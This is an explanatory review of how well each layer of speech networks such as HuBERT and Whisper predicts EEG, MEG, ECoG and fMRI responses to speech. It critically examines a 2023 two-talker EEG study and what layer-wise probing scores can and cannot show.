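# Early and late layers as predictors of brain responses to speech, and what layer-wise probing of language models can conclude from accuracy

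## What it means to predict a signal from a layer

Alickovic, Dorszewski and colleagues (*Predicting EEG Responses to Attended Speech via Deep Neural Networks for Speech*, 2023) played audiobooks to listeners and ran the same recordings through a neural network. The network's early layers predicted the listeners' brain signals better than its later layers did. Researchers who study language models get a similar ranking when they test how well they can recover a property, such as a word's part of speech, from each layer. Both results raise the question of what we can conclude from a layer's score about what the layer does.

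### Networks and layers

A neural network turns an input into an output in successive steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes on a new list. The numbers in this new list are the layer's activations for that input. Early layers are near the input, and late layers are near the output. When the input is a recording of speech, each layer produces one list for every short slice of sound, so its activations form a table with a row for each slice and a column for each number in the list.

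The relevant networks are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer layer, or block, as two main steps. The first is attention, which gives each position in the sequence a weighted mixture of information from other positions. A position is a slice of sound in a speech model and a token (a word or a piece of one) in a language model. In the second step, a small feed-forward network transforms each position separately. The block adds the result of each step to the numbers it received, and the running total is called the residual stream.

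Write h₁ for the running total after layer 1, and F₂ for whatever layer 2 computes from it. The rule, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states for any layer, is then

h₂ = h₁ + F₂(h₁)

The total after the last layer is therefore the sum of the input's embedding (its first numerical encoding) and the contributions of all the layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that information added by a layer stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. They saw hints that some components do delete information.

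This matters for layer-by-layer scores because "the activations of layer 5" usually means the running total after layer 5, which includes everything that layers 1 to 4 added. Suppose layer 2 records the pitch of the voice in a few columns of the table, and layers 3 to 5 write only to other columns. A regression on layer 5 can put all its weight on the pitch columns and ignore the rest, and it will predict pitch exactly as well as a regression on layer 2. (The plain sum is a simplification. Early transformers also rescale the numbers at the output of each block.)

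### Three speech models

HuBERT (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) and wav2vec 2.0 (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) learn from sound without transcripts. Both start with seven convolutional layers, which summarize the raw waveform over short windows and produce a list of numbers about every 20 milliseconds. The smaller "BASE" version of each then has 12 transformer layers, which each output 768 numbers per time step. During training, the developers mask stretches of the convolutional layers' output, and the network learns to fill them in from the sound on either side.

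HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 are both trained to fill in masked slices of speech, but their targets differ. Hsu and colleagues first sorted slices of speech into 100 clusters by their acoustic features and trained HuBERT to predict the cluster of each masked slice. They then formed 500 new clusters from the activations of the trained network's sixth layer and ran the training again with those as targets. wav2vec 2.0 instead has to pick out the true sound unit for a masked slice from among 100 distractors taken from other masked moments of the same utterance.

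In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained Whisper on text as well as sound, using 680,000 hours of audio with matching transcripts. Its encoder processes the sound, and its decoder generates the transcript token by token from the encoder's output and the text so far. The encoder and decoder have the same number of layers, from 4 each in the smallest version to 32 each in the largest.

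Layers at the same relative depth in different models may therefore hold different kinds of information. The last layer of HuBERT is used to predict clusters of sounds, while the last encoder layer of Whisper feeds a decoder that produces words.

### What EEG can resolve

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages at the scalp. The currents that produce these voltages flow several centimeters below the electrodes, and the skull blurs the signal. Each electrode picks up a weighted sum of many sources, and *Spatial and temporal resolutions of EEG* puts the spatial resolution of scalp EEG at around 5 to 9 centimeters. But EEG tracks electrical activity directly and fast enough to follow speech as it unfolds.

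Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the magnetic fields that accompany the same brain activity. *Revolutionizing Pediatric Neurophysiology With Magnetoencephalography* reports tests on a model skull with 32 artificial sources at known positions. The average location error was about 3 millimeters for MEG and 7 to 8 for EEG. These errors are far smaller than 5 to 9 centimeters, but locating an artificial source is easier than separating the many sources active at once in a living brain. *Effects of Spatial Pattern Scale of Brain Activity on the Sensitivity* reports that both methods blur heavily at the sensors.

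Functional MRI (fMRI) infers activity from changes in blood oxygen. The same comparison lists its spatial resolution as 3 to 4 millimeters in a 3-tesla scanner. Blood flow responds over seconds, during which a speaker says several words. *Inferring neural sources from electroencephalography* treats that delay as a biological limit that faster scanning does not remove.

Electrocorticography (ECoG) comes closest to having both spatial and temporal precision, because surgeons place the electrodes on the surface of the brain. *Advanced Bioelectrical Signal Processing Methods* gives it a resolution of about 1 centimeter and 5 milliseconds. *Large-scale brain networks and intra-axial tumor surgery* notes that the procedure is invasive and its coverage of the brain is limited.

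When a layer predicts EEG well, the result gives good information about when the brain responded but very little about where. The predictable part of the signal could come from regions that process sound, regions that process words, or both.

### From activations to a score

An encoding model is a regression, usually linear, that predicts a recorded brain signal. Its inputs can be simple features of the stimulus, such as loudness, or the activations of a network that has processed the same sound. In the linear form that Holdgraf, Rieger and colleagues (2017) set out in *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology*, the prediction at each moment is a weighted sum of the features at that moment and at several earlier ones:

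predicted signal at time t = sum over all features i and lags j of [weight(i, j) × feature i at time t − j]

The lags allow for the time the brain takes to respond. When the target is EEG, such a model is called a temporal response function, or TRF. In *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli*, Crosse, Zuk and colleagues (2021) use the term for the fitted weights rather than the model.

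A layer with 768 activations, at 40 lags, needs 30,720 weights for every electrode. Holdgraf and colleagues offer a rule of thumb of at least ten data points per feature, which at 100 EEG samples a second would mean about 51 minutes of listening. With less data, a regression easily fits chance patterns in the recording. Researchers add a penalty that keeps the weights small, and they judge the model only on held-out data, meaning stretches of the recording that they did not use for fitting. In cross-validation, each stretch is held out in turn. The stretches have to be continuous because neighboring EEG samples resemble each other, so testing a model on samples right next to its training samples would inflate its score.

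The prediction score is the correlation between the predicted and the recorded signal on held-out data. It is 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation. Getting the shape of the signal right but its amplitude wrong does not lower the correlation. Some studies instead report R², the share of variance explained, which amplitude errors do lower and which can be negative on held-out data.

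In practice, no layer can score 1. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* explains that an encoding model can predict only the part of the brain's response that repeats when the stimulus repeats. The highest score possible under this limit is called the noise ceiling. To estimate it, researchers play a stimulus many times, split the responses at random into two groups, average each group, and score one average against the other. If the ceiling at some electrode were a correlation of 0.10, a layer scoring 0.05 would reach half the ceiling and explain a quarter of the variance that any model could explain (0.05² divided by 0.10²). All layers that predict the same signal share one ceiling, so it doesn't affect their ranking, but comparing their scores with it can show that even the best layer misses most of what is predictable.

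A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's activations. Its score is usually accuracy, the share of held-out cases it gets right. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces the method to neuroscience, where researchers first used it to read brain activity. Probing a layer and predicting EEG from it are formally alike because both map the layer's activations to a prediction.

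To get a layer profile, researchers repeat either procedure for every layer and plot the scores against depth. For example, an invented network has three layers, each of which produces a single number per slice of sound. A researcher fits one regression per layer, without lags, to predict the voltage at one electrode from that number. The regressions are fitted on the first part of the recording, and all three weights are positive. The researcher then scores the predictions at five held-out moments.

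| Moment | Recorded EEG | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| **Prediction score** | | **0.9** | **0.4** | **0.2** |

The table lists activations instead of predictions because, with one number per layer, a positive weight and an added constant leave the correlation unchanged. For layer 1 the calculation runs as follows. Every column has a mean of 3. Subtracting it gives −2, 0, −1, 2, 1 for the EEG and −1, 0, −2, 2, 1 for the layer. The products of the pairs add up to 9, the squares in each column add up to 10, and 9 divided by 10 is 0.9. The profile falls with depth, and layer 1 wins. (Real scores are much lower. The best layer in the 2023 study averaged about 0.05.)

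Now suppose that the loudness of the recording, before it enters the network, also runs 2, 3, 1, 5, 4. Layer 1 has then passed its input along unchanged, and the 0.9 is due to the sound itself, but the profile would look the same.

### Availability, use and computation

Researchers may use a profile to claim that a property is available, used or computed at a layer, with each claim stronger than the last. A property is available if someone can read it from the layer's activations. It is used if the network relies on it at that layer, so that removing it there would change the output. It is computed there if the layer itself produces it from inputs that did not yet contain it in that form. Unlike a probing profile, an EEG profile has a voltage as its target rather than a named property. A high score therefore shows that something in the activations varies with the brain's response, but researchers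 still have to identify what it is.

Information can be available in a signal before the system has computed anything from it. Neuroscientists often illustrate this with an example that Ivanova and colleagues call "decoding from the retina." Whatever a person recognizes by sight depends on signals from the eye, so a powerful enough decoder could work out from the retina's activity alone whether the person is looking at a face or a chair. But the retina does not recognize either object, since recognition happens later, in the brain.

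By the data processing inequality, if each stage of a system depends only on the stage before it, no stage can hold information about the original input that the previous stage lacked. An unlimited probe could therefore decode from an early layer anything it could decode from a late one, and it would do at least as well with the raw input as with any layer.

For this reason, researchers usually restrict the probe, most often to a linear model. Its accuracy can then rise with depth, as the network rearranges information into a form that a weighted sum can extract. Ivanova and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Alain and Bengio, which found that object categories became easier to separate linearly in deeper layers of image-recognition networks. Whether information counts as available therefore depends on the method used to extract it. A linear probe also only approximates what the network's next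 layer can use, since most steps between layers are nonlinear and can draw on information that the probe misses.

A network does not necessarily use the information that a probe can decode from its activations. Ivanova and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues inserted a property at random into half of the inputs. Their probes could decode the property from the network, which suggests that activations can carry information irrelevant to the task. To test whether the network uses the information, a researcher has to alter the activations and observe what happens to the output.

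Even a successful intervention doesn't show which layer performs a computation. Suppose a researcher removes part-of-speech information from an early layer and the network's performance drops. Ivanova and colleagues point out that the network might still process parts of speech several layers later, with the early layer only supplying the information. A researcher could also place the computation too late, because a property computed at layer 2 may remain in the residual stream and still be readable and in use at layer 9.

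To support a claim that a layer performs a computation, a researcher has to show how the layer turns an input into a result. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, reserve the narrow technical sense of "mechanistic" for causal accounts of this kind. One of their examples is the induction head, an attention component that helps a language model continue the sequence ABABA with B. Some heads search for an earlier A, and others attend to the token that came after it. This account specifies an input, an operation and a result, which no layer profile does. It is still incomplete, because it doesn't explain how the model identifies ABABA as a repeating pattern.

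## Scoring each layer against EEG: the two-talker study

People with hearing loss often struggle to follow one voice among several, and hearing-aid researchers would like to tell from a listener's brain signals which voice the listener is trying to follow. They usually predict the EEG from acoustic features, such as loudness, that are computed from the sound by a fixed formula. Alickovic and colleagues, six of whom worked for the hearing-aid company Oticon or its Eriksholm Research Centre, wanted to know whether the activations of a speech network would predict the EEG better. Ranking the layers was a smaller part of the project and takes up one short paragraph of their four-page paper, presented at a biomedical engineering conference in July 2023. The paper omits several details needed to repeat the analysis.

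### The experiment

The listeners were 17 native Danish speakers with normal hearing and a mean age of 29. Each heard two Danish audiobooks at once, from loudspeakers 30 degrees to the left and right. A woman read a story about traveling in the Himalayas, and a man read a biography. Before each block of four trials, an on-screen cue and five seconds of the target voice showed the listener whom to follow. Each trial lasted about a minute and ended with two questions about the target story. After one practice trial, each listener completed 32 more, which gave about 31 minutes of usable EEG.

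The target was the man as often as the woman, and on the left as often as on the right. Without this balance, a regression could pick up differences between the two voices or sides. *A Tutorial on Auditory Attention Identification Methods* (Alickovic, Lunner and colleagues, 2019) describes the problem in an older data set, where each listener attended to the same side throughout. Models fitted to such listeners tend to identify the attended talker much more accurately than those fitted to listeners who attended to both sides.

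Alickovic and colleagues recorded from 64 electrodes and measured each voltage relative to the average of two electrodes behind the ears. They removed signal components that did not come from the brain, kept only fluctuations between 1 and 10 Hz, and stored 100 samples per second. The filter removes any response faster than 10 Hz from the target. It also favors features that follow loudness, because the loudness of speech rises and falls mostly at the slow rates the filter keeps.

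To get the activations, the researchers fed HuBERT a clean recording of the attended audiobook alone, although the listeners heard it mixed with a second voice.

Alickovic and colleagues compared three versions of HuBERT. The English network was the original BASE version, which Hsu and colleagues had trained on 960 hours of English audiobooks. For the Danish network, Alickovic and colleagues started from random weights and used about 65 hours of Danish speech, a fifth of which they set aside for validation. They made the third network by continuing to train the English one on the Danish speech, using 250 clusters of the Danish network's layer-9 activations as targets.

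### Fitting the regression

The regression needs a table that contains the past values of each feature as well as the present one. Suppose the only feature is loudness, with the values 2, 5, 3 and 1 at four successive samples, and the model uses lags of 0, 1 and 2 samples. The lagged feature matrix, H, then looks like this:

| Sample | Lag 0 | Lag 1 | Lag 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

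Samples 1 and 2 lack a complete history, so the researcher either drops them or fills the gaps with zeros. A layer with 768 activations needs 768 such blocks of columns side by side. The recorded EEG forms a second matrix, R, with a row for each sample and a column for each electrode. The weights form a third, W, and the predicted EEG is the product HW.

Ridge regression, the method in this study, chooses the weights that minimize

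‖R − HW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the sum of the squared prediction errors. The second is the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. At the minimum the derivative with respect to W is zero, so

−2Hᵀ(R − HW) + 2λW = 0

and solving for W gives

W = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹HᵀR

Here Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns exchanged, and I is the identity matrix. HᵀR measures how closely each lagged feature goes along with the voltage at each electrode. HᵀH measures how closely the lagged features go along with one another, and inverting it keeps the model from counting the same information twice. (Alickovic and colleagues print the formula without the transpose on the last H. The matrix sizes do not match that way, and the 2019 tutorial has the correct form.)

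With a single feature h and a single electrode r, the formula reduces to

w = Σhr / (Σh² + λ)

If Σhr is 50 and Σh² is 100, the weight is 0.5 without a penalty and 0.25 when λ is 100. If the model has only one weight, halving it doesn't change the correlation. With thousands of weights, however, the penalty shrinks some far more than others. It has the strongest effect on combinations of features that vary little in the recording, so the choice of λ can change a layer's score and possibly its rank.

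For this reason Crosse and colleagues tune λ separately for each feature set they compare, since each is likely to need a different amount of shrinkage. In the tutorial, Alickovic and colleagues say this kind of model is very sensitive to λ and that researchers usually try values from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁸.

The 2023 paper does not report the values of λ, the range of lags or how the researchers divided the trials between fitting and testing. It also does not report whether they first reduced the 768 activations to a smaller number. If they did not, and if they used lags from 0 to 300 milliseconds, which Crosse and colleagues consider typical for cortical responses, H would have 31 × 768 = 23,808 columns. All 32 trials together provide 188,800 rows, or about eight per column. That is below Holdgraf and colleagues' rule of thumb of ten, so the fit would have depended heavily on the penalty.

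A later master's thesis, O'Brien and Engström's *Brain-to-Language Model* (2026), describes its method more fully. They reduced the 1,024 activations of a Whisper layer to 10 principal components, the weighted sums that preserve the most variance. They used lags from half a second before the sound to one second after it, and held out each of nine trials in turn.

Once they had the weights, Alickovic and colleagues correlated the predicted EEG with the recorded EEG at each electrode and averaged the correlations over all 64. They did this for each layer of each network and for several sets of acoustic features.

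### The scores

The table lists the average correlations that Alickovic and colleagues report. The third column shows the square of each correlation, which is roughly the share of the EEG's variance explained. The last column shows their normalized score, which is the squared correlation divided by that of the best acoustic set.

| Predictors | Correlation | Squared | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
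| English HuBERT, layer 1 | 0.051 | 0.26% | 1.47 |
| English HuBERT, layer 5 | 0.054 | 0.29% | 1.65 |
| English HuBERT, layer 12 | 0.050 | 0.25% | 1.42 |
| Danish HuBERT, layer 1 | 0.035 | 0.12% | 0.69 |
| Danish HuBERT, layer 12 | 0.015 | 0.02% | 0.13 |
| All loudness features | 0.042 | 0.18% | 1.00 |
| Loudness alone | 0.039 | 0.15% | 0.86 |
| All acoustic features | 0.038 | 0.14% | 0.82 |
| Spectral summary (MFCC) | 0.037 | 0.14% | 0.78 |
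| Spectrogram | 0.032 | 0.10% | 0.58 |
| Pitch | 0.029 | 0.08% | 0.48 |

For layer 5 of the English network, the normalized score is (0.054 / 0.042)², or about 1.65, so the layer explains roughly 65% more variance than the best acoustic set. Both explain very little of the variance, 0.29% for the layer and 0.18% for the acoustic set. This is normal for EEG, because most of the signal is unrelated to the speech. According to the 2019 tutorial, the prediction errors of all such linear models are about as large as the signal.

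The squared values are only approximate because they are squares of average correlations. Squaring an average correlation can underestimate the average variance explained, more so the more the electrodes differ. For example, if half the electrodes had a correlation of 0 and half had 0.108, the average would still be 0.054 and its square 0.29%, but the average of the squared correlations would be 0.58%.

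The model with all the acoustic features scored 0.038, while the loudness features alone scored 0.042, probably because the extra features led the regression to fit more noise. A low score may therefore mean that a set of features contains useful information that the regression could not extract from half an hour of EEG. A layer could score low for the same reason if it spreads the useful information over more of its activations than other layers do.

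To test whether the networks beat the acoustic features, Alickovic and colleagues ran a t-test over the 64 electrodes for each network's best layer. The English network and the third network, which was trained further on Danish, scored significantly above 1. The Danish network scored well below that at both layers in the table. Even its layer 1, at 0.035, scored below the MFCC features, a standard summary of the sound's spectrum that also supplied the labels for its training.

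### Identifying the attended talker

The researchers also used the predictions to tell which talker a listener was following. They fitted one model to the attended speech and another to the ignored speech, predicted the EEG from each, and chose the talker whose speech gave the higher average correlation. Predictions from the best acoustic features identified the correct talker in 75% of trials, and those from layer 5 of the English network did so in 79%, compared with 50% for guessing.

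With 17 listeners and 32 trials each, there were 544 decisions, so the improvement amounts to about 22 more correct ones, or 1.3 per listener. A t-test over the 17 listeners gave p = 0.032. (The paper also gives standard deviations of 43% and 40%. A single right-or-wrong outcome with a 75% chance of success has a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25), or 43%, so these figures probably describe individual trials and not differences between listeners.)

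Here the test used listeners as its unit of analysis, which is right for a claim about listeners in general. But three networks with 12 layers each give 36 candidates for the best set of network features, far more than the number of acoustic sets. If the researchers picked layer 5 by its results on the same trials, that choice could account for some of the gain.

Judging from the description of the method, each talker's speech apparently went through the model that matched its role, attended or ignored. If so, the percentages measure how often the attended speech predicted the EEG better than the ignored speech did. A hearing aid could not match models to talkers this way, because it would have no advance information about which talker the listener was attending to.

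Alickovic and colleagues call their results "consistently higher than those described in neuroscientific literature". For comparison, in the tutorial they used the same kind of regression with loudness as the only feature, and it identified the attended talker in 76% of trials in one data set and 71% in another. When they reversed the regression to reconstruct the loudness of the speech from the EEG, accuracy rose to 86% and 84%. They also caution there against ranking methods by these numbers, and the recordings differ from those of 2023. Still, 79% looks good for a model that predicts EEG from speech, though it seems unremarkable for the field as a whole.

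### How much the layer ranking can support

The English network's profile is almost flat. Layer 12 keeps 93% of the correlation at layer 5 and about 86% of the variance explained. Layers 1 and 12 differ by 0.001. For comparison, the full set of loudness features scored 0.003 higher than loudness alone, which is nearly as large as the gap of 0.004 between the English network's layers 5 and 12. (The paper prints the score of layer 12 as 0.05, so rounding may hide a slightly larger or smaller gap.)

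The Danish profile is steep. The correlation at layer 12 is only 43% of that at layer 1, and the variance explained is only 18% of that at layer 1. Early layers predict best in both networks, but in the other network the late layers do nearly as well. Any explanation of the ranking has to account for this difference.

Alickovic and colleagues base the claim about early layers on an analysis of variance that compared layers 1 to 5 with layers 6 to 12 and gave p < 0.05. They do not report the size of the difference, which networks they included in the test, or whether its data points were listeners, electrodes or layers. They also do not explain why they divided the layers after the fifth, which is the English network's best layer, rather than in the middle, which would be the most obvious place. If they chose this boundary after seeing the scores rather than before, the p-value is too small,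 because a boundary next to the peak makes a difference between the groups more likely even when scores vary across layers only by chance.

If the data points were electrodes, as in the comparison with acoustic features, there is another problem. Crosse and colleagues point out that neighboring EEG channels are not independent of each other, so standard tests of a model's fit do not apply. The effect can be large. When n measurements all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is only as precise as the average of

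n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent measurements. For 64 electrodes and an assumed ρ of 0.1, that is about nine. For a ρ of 0.5, it is about two. A t-test that treats all 64 as independent will then report far too much certainty. And even a correct test over electrodes would only concern the electrodes on these 17 heads. For a claim about listeners, one could take the difference between early and late layers for each listener and test the 17 differences.

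Averaging over all electrodes may also have flattened the profile. Early layers could predict some electrodes best and later layers others, and the two trends would partly cancel. A whole-scalp average also includes electrodes that barely respond to speech, which lowers every layer's score and shrinks the absolute differences between layers. Crosse and colleagues average only 12 electrodes that respond to sound in their guide's worked example.

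The most serious difficulty is that the listeners heard Danish, while the network with the highest scores had learned only from English. The two languages share many sounds, and the rhythm and loudness of speech are easy to measure in any language, so it is plausible that the English network's early layers transfer well. Its later layers could contain patterns that are specific to English words and of little use for Danish ones. Late layers might score slightly lower because the predictable part of the EEG reflects mostly sound, or because these layers suit Danish poorly, and the English network's scores across layers fit both explanations.

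Comparing the Danish and English networks doesn't settle the matter, because the Danish one also had only about a fifteenth of the training data. It scored lower even at layer 1, where knowledge of words should matter least, which suggests that the shortage of data hurt it at every layer. Its steep decline could mean that EEG mostly reflects sound, or that 65 hours of speech were not enough to train useful late layers. Training an English network on 65 hours would help separate these explanations. If its scores for the same EEG also fell steeply in later layers, the amount of data would be the likely cause.

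The third network had both the English and the Danish recordings, so its profile is the most informative of the three. The paper's text reports that this network's best layer beat the acoustic features, but it does not give a score for each layer.

### The researchers' interpretation

Alickovic and colleagues cautiously describe the advantage of early layers as consistent with studies that found a hierarchy of speech processing in the auditory cortex. They conclude that speech networks can extract information that correlates with this hierarchy. They cite an earlier ECoG study by Li and colleagues that gave them reason to expect such a link. In that study, the layers of speech networks predicted responses along the auditory pathway better than acoustic and phonetic features did, and HuBERT predicted them best.

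Their result is compatible with a hierarchy but does not test for one. In such a hierarchy, early layers predict early stages of the brain's processing and late layers predict later ones. Testing for this requires comparing layers across brain regions or response times. Alickovic and colleagues combined all electrodes and lags into one score per layer, so they could order the layers but had no stages of processing to match them with. Loudness might also account for most of the early layers' score, since it predicts the EEG fairly well without any network.

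These objections matter less for the study's main purpose, because an engineer who wants better predictions of EEG can use layer 5 without knowing why it works. Features from a network with no training in Danish also predicted Danish listeners' EEG better than acoustic features that researchers in this field commonly use. This finding needs to be confirmed in a test that treats listeners as the unit, but the margin of 0.012 is three times the margin between layers 5 and 12.

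Alickovic and colleagues refer to a 2023 University of Stuttgart master's thesis by Tobias Dorszewski, the paper's second author, for details of how the Danish networks were trained. Later theses at Lund University continued the work with other networks, but mostly on different questions. In *Acoustic Degradation Affects Neural Measures of Speech Tracking and Understanding*, Müller and Thulin (2025) studied listeners with hearing impairment and combined loudness, phonemes and the outputs of all of Whisper's layers in one model. The correlation rose from 0.032 with loudness alone to 0.038, but they found no significant improvement in telling attended from ignored speech. Because the layers entered the model together, the increase cannot be attributed to particular layers.

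Löwgren and Nabage (2025), in *Linguistic and Syllabic Embeddings as Predictors in Auditory Attention Decoding*, found that wav2vec 2.0 activations also predict EEG reliably when two people talk, even with moderate background noise. O'Brien and Engström, two of whose supervisors co-wrote the 2023 paper, used activations only from the last layer of Whisper's encoder, so they could not rank the layers. *Deep learning models reveal how context and listener attention* does rank Whisper's layers with two talkers, and reports that the later layers predicted responses to attended speech better than the early ones.

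## Comparing the result with other recordings and models

Later layers sometimes predict brain responses better than early ones. Anderson, Davis and Lalor (2024), in *Deep-learning models reveal how context and listener attention shape electrophysiological correlates*, reanalyzed two public sets of EEG recordings and found that Whisper's last encoder layers predicted them best. They also tested HuBERT, the network that Alickovic and colleagues used, and its best predictions came from layer 9 of 12 rather than layer 5.

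### Whisper's layers and the listener's attention

In one set of recordings, 19 people listened to about an hour of *The Old Man and the Sea*, read by one man. Anderson and colleagues used a version of Whisper with six encoder layers. For each listener, they scored every layer and calculated the rank correlation between score and depth, which is 1 if each layer scores higher than the one before it and −1 if each scores lower. The correlation averaged 0.77 across listeners.

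A rank correlation measures the order of the layers' scores but not the size of the differences between them, so a profile that rises by 0.001 per layer and one that rises by 0.01 both get a 1. The prediction scores were about as low as in the Danish study. A model with loudness and its increases as features scored 0.041, and adding Whisper's layer 6 raised this to 0.056, which increased the variance explained from about 0.17% to 0.31%.

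In the other set, 27 people heard two audiobooks at once for half an hour, one in each ear, and paid attention to only one. The researchers predicted the same EEG separately from Whisper's activations for the attended story and for the ignored story. The rank correlation between layer depth and prediction accuracy was 0.78 for the attended story and −0.26 for the ignored one. For the ignored story, no layer of Whisper improved on loudness.

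Anderson and colleagues ran this comparison to rule out the possibility that Whisper's late layers might predict brain responses better merely because they filter sound much as the brain does. If that were the reason, the late layers should also do better for the ignored story, because the brain still responds to its sound. Instead, prediction accuracy for the ignored story fell from the early layers to the late ones.

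The average rank correlation of −0.26 was significantly below zero (p = 0.01). If ignored speech evokes a weaker response, the layer rankings would be less reliable, but that noise would pull the average toward zero. A difference between the two recordings is also an unlikely cause, since 15 listeners attended to one story and 12 to the other. Which layers predict best therefore seems to depend partly on whether the listener is attending to the speech.

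### Why HuBERT peaked at layer 5 and at layer 9

Anderson and colleagues also compared 12-layer versions of three networks on the single-talker recordings. Whisper did best at layer 12, HuBERT at layer 9 and wav2vec 2.0 at layer 7. The best layers of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 scored 0.057 and 0.055, and the difference was not significant. The listeners, the audiobook and the regression were the same for all three networks, so the differences in best layer must come from the networks.

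That cannot be the whole explanation for HuBERT's two peaks, because both studies used a HuBERT network with the same number of layers. The studies differed in many other ways:

| | Alickovic and colleagues | Anderson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the speech | Danish | English |
| Language HuBERT learned from | English | English |
| Talkers | Two | One |
| EEG per listener | 31 minutes | About an hour |
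| Frequencies kept | 1–10 Hz | 0.5–8 Hz |
| Features per layer | 768, unless reduced | 10 principal components |
| Sound available to the network | Not reported | Up to 30 seconds, past only |
| Acoustic features added | None | Loudness and its increases, in some models |

The networks may also have differed. Alickovic and colleagues say their English network was trained on labels from 100 clusters of MFCC features, which matches only the first of the published network's two rounds of training. They may have used the published network and shortened its description. If their network had only the first round, however, an earlier peak would be less surprising, because Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022) note in *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* that phonetic information peaks at a lower layer after that round.

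Chance could also explain part of the disagreement. The English network's profile in the Danish study was so flat that a slightly different sample of listeners could move the peak by several layers.

The number of talkers is probably not the main cause. With Whisper, the rank correlation was almost the same for a single talker as for the attended talker of two. The listeners and audiobooks were different, though, and none of these studies included the same comparison with HuBERT.

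*Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks* (Li, Anumanchipalli and colleagues, 2023) gives better evidence that language matters. The study recorded responses from electrodes on the surface of the brain while native English speakers listened to English and Mandarin. An English-trained HuBERT predicted the responses to English better than the responses to Mandarin, and the gap grew with depth. Each score is a multiple of the variance explained by a set of acoustic and phonetic features. The gap was 0.21 at layer 1 and 0.31 at layer 10. In Mandarin speakers, a Mandarin-trained HuBERT predicted the responses to Mandarin better, again with a larger gap in deeper layers.

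An unfamiliar language therefore lowers the scores of late layers more than those of early ones, which could shift a peak toward the input. The increase of 0.10 is twice the gap between the normalized scores of layers 1 and 12 in the two-talker study, though the two are only roughly comparable because the signals and acoustic features differ. But in these tests the language was unfamiliar to both the listener and the network, whereas the Danish listeners understood what they heard. To isolate the network's contribution, one could play English to English speakers and compare the profiles of the English-trained and Mandarin-trained networks.

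The filter alone does not seem to favor early layers. *Representational Alignment between Deep Neural Networks and Human Brain in Speech Processing* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the same 1 to 10 Hz filter as the Danish study, and its EEG recordings most resembled layer 11 of a 12-layer network. This evidence is indirect because the study used a version of HuBERT that also processes video, and a similarity measure instead of a prediction score.

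Anderson and colleagues varied the amount of sound available to Whisper, but only for layer 6. Its score rose from 0.051 with half a second of sound to 0.056 with ten seconds. If early layers gain less from a long context, a shorter one would flatten the profile across layers, but checking this would require the same test on every layer. They also tried 20 and 40 principal components instead of 10 and found diminishing returns.

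None of these studies varied the conditions in the table one at a time to see how HuBERT's profile changed. Much of this could be done without new EEG. A researcher with the Danish recordings could adopt the English study's filter, context window and number of components one by one and see whether the peak moves. Separating the effects of language and the number of talkers would require more recordings.

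### Other ways of recording the brain

Four more studies extend the comparison to other signals. *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* (Ciferri, Boccato and colleagues, 2026) uses electrode recordings from nine patients who listened to a half-hour podcast. *Hierarchical Speech Representations in Whisper Align with MEG Responses* (Hamada, Sugimoto and colleagues, 2026) uses MEG recordings from two people listening to Japanese stories.

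The other two studies used fMRI. In *Self-supervised models of audio effectively explain human cortical responses to speech*, Vaidya, Jain and Huth (2022) scanned six people while they listened to more than five hours of spoken stories. In *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023) tested how well 19 trained networks predicted the responses of 28 people to two-second natural sounds.

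The table gives the layer that performed best in each case. The superior temporal gyrus is a region of auditory cortex beyond the primary area, and much of it responds to speech.

| Study | Signal | Model | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alickovic and colleagues | EEG, attended talker of two | HuBERT, English | 5 of 12 |
| Anderson and colleagues | EEG, one talker | HuBERT | 9 of 12 |
| Anderson and colleagues | EEG, one talker | wav2vec 2.0 | 7 of 12 |
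| Anderson and colleagues | EEG, one talker | Whisper | 12 of 12 |
| Anderson and colleagues | EEG, attended talker of two | Whisper | 6 of 6 |
| Luo and colleagues | EEG, noise with matching video | AV-HuBERT | 11 of 12 |
| Hamada and colleagues | MEG, two listeners | Whisper | 12 of 12 in one, 7 of 12 in the other |
| Li and colleagues | Cortical electrodes, primary auditory cortex | HuBERT | No clear best |
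| Li and colleagues | Cortical electrodes, superior temporal gyrus | HuBERT | 10 of 12 |
| Ciferri and colleagues | Cortical electrodes, all regions | Whisper | 4 of 6 |
| Vaidya and colleagues | fMRI, whole cortex | HuBERT | 9 of 12 |
| Tuckute and colleagues | fMRI, primary auditory cortex | Most of 19 networks | Middle |
| Tuckute and colleagues | fMRI, other auditory cortex | Most of 19 networks | Deep |

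Except in the two-talker study, these researchers mostly found the best match in the middle or later layers of the network. Li and colleagues did find that layer 1 had a clear advantage for the auditory nerve and the midbrain, which process sound before it reaches the cortex. However, they simulated those responses with biophysical models instead of recording them, so this part of the result compares one model with another.

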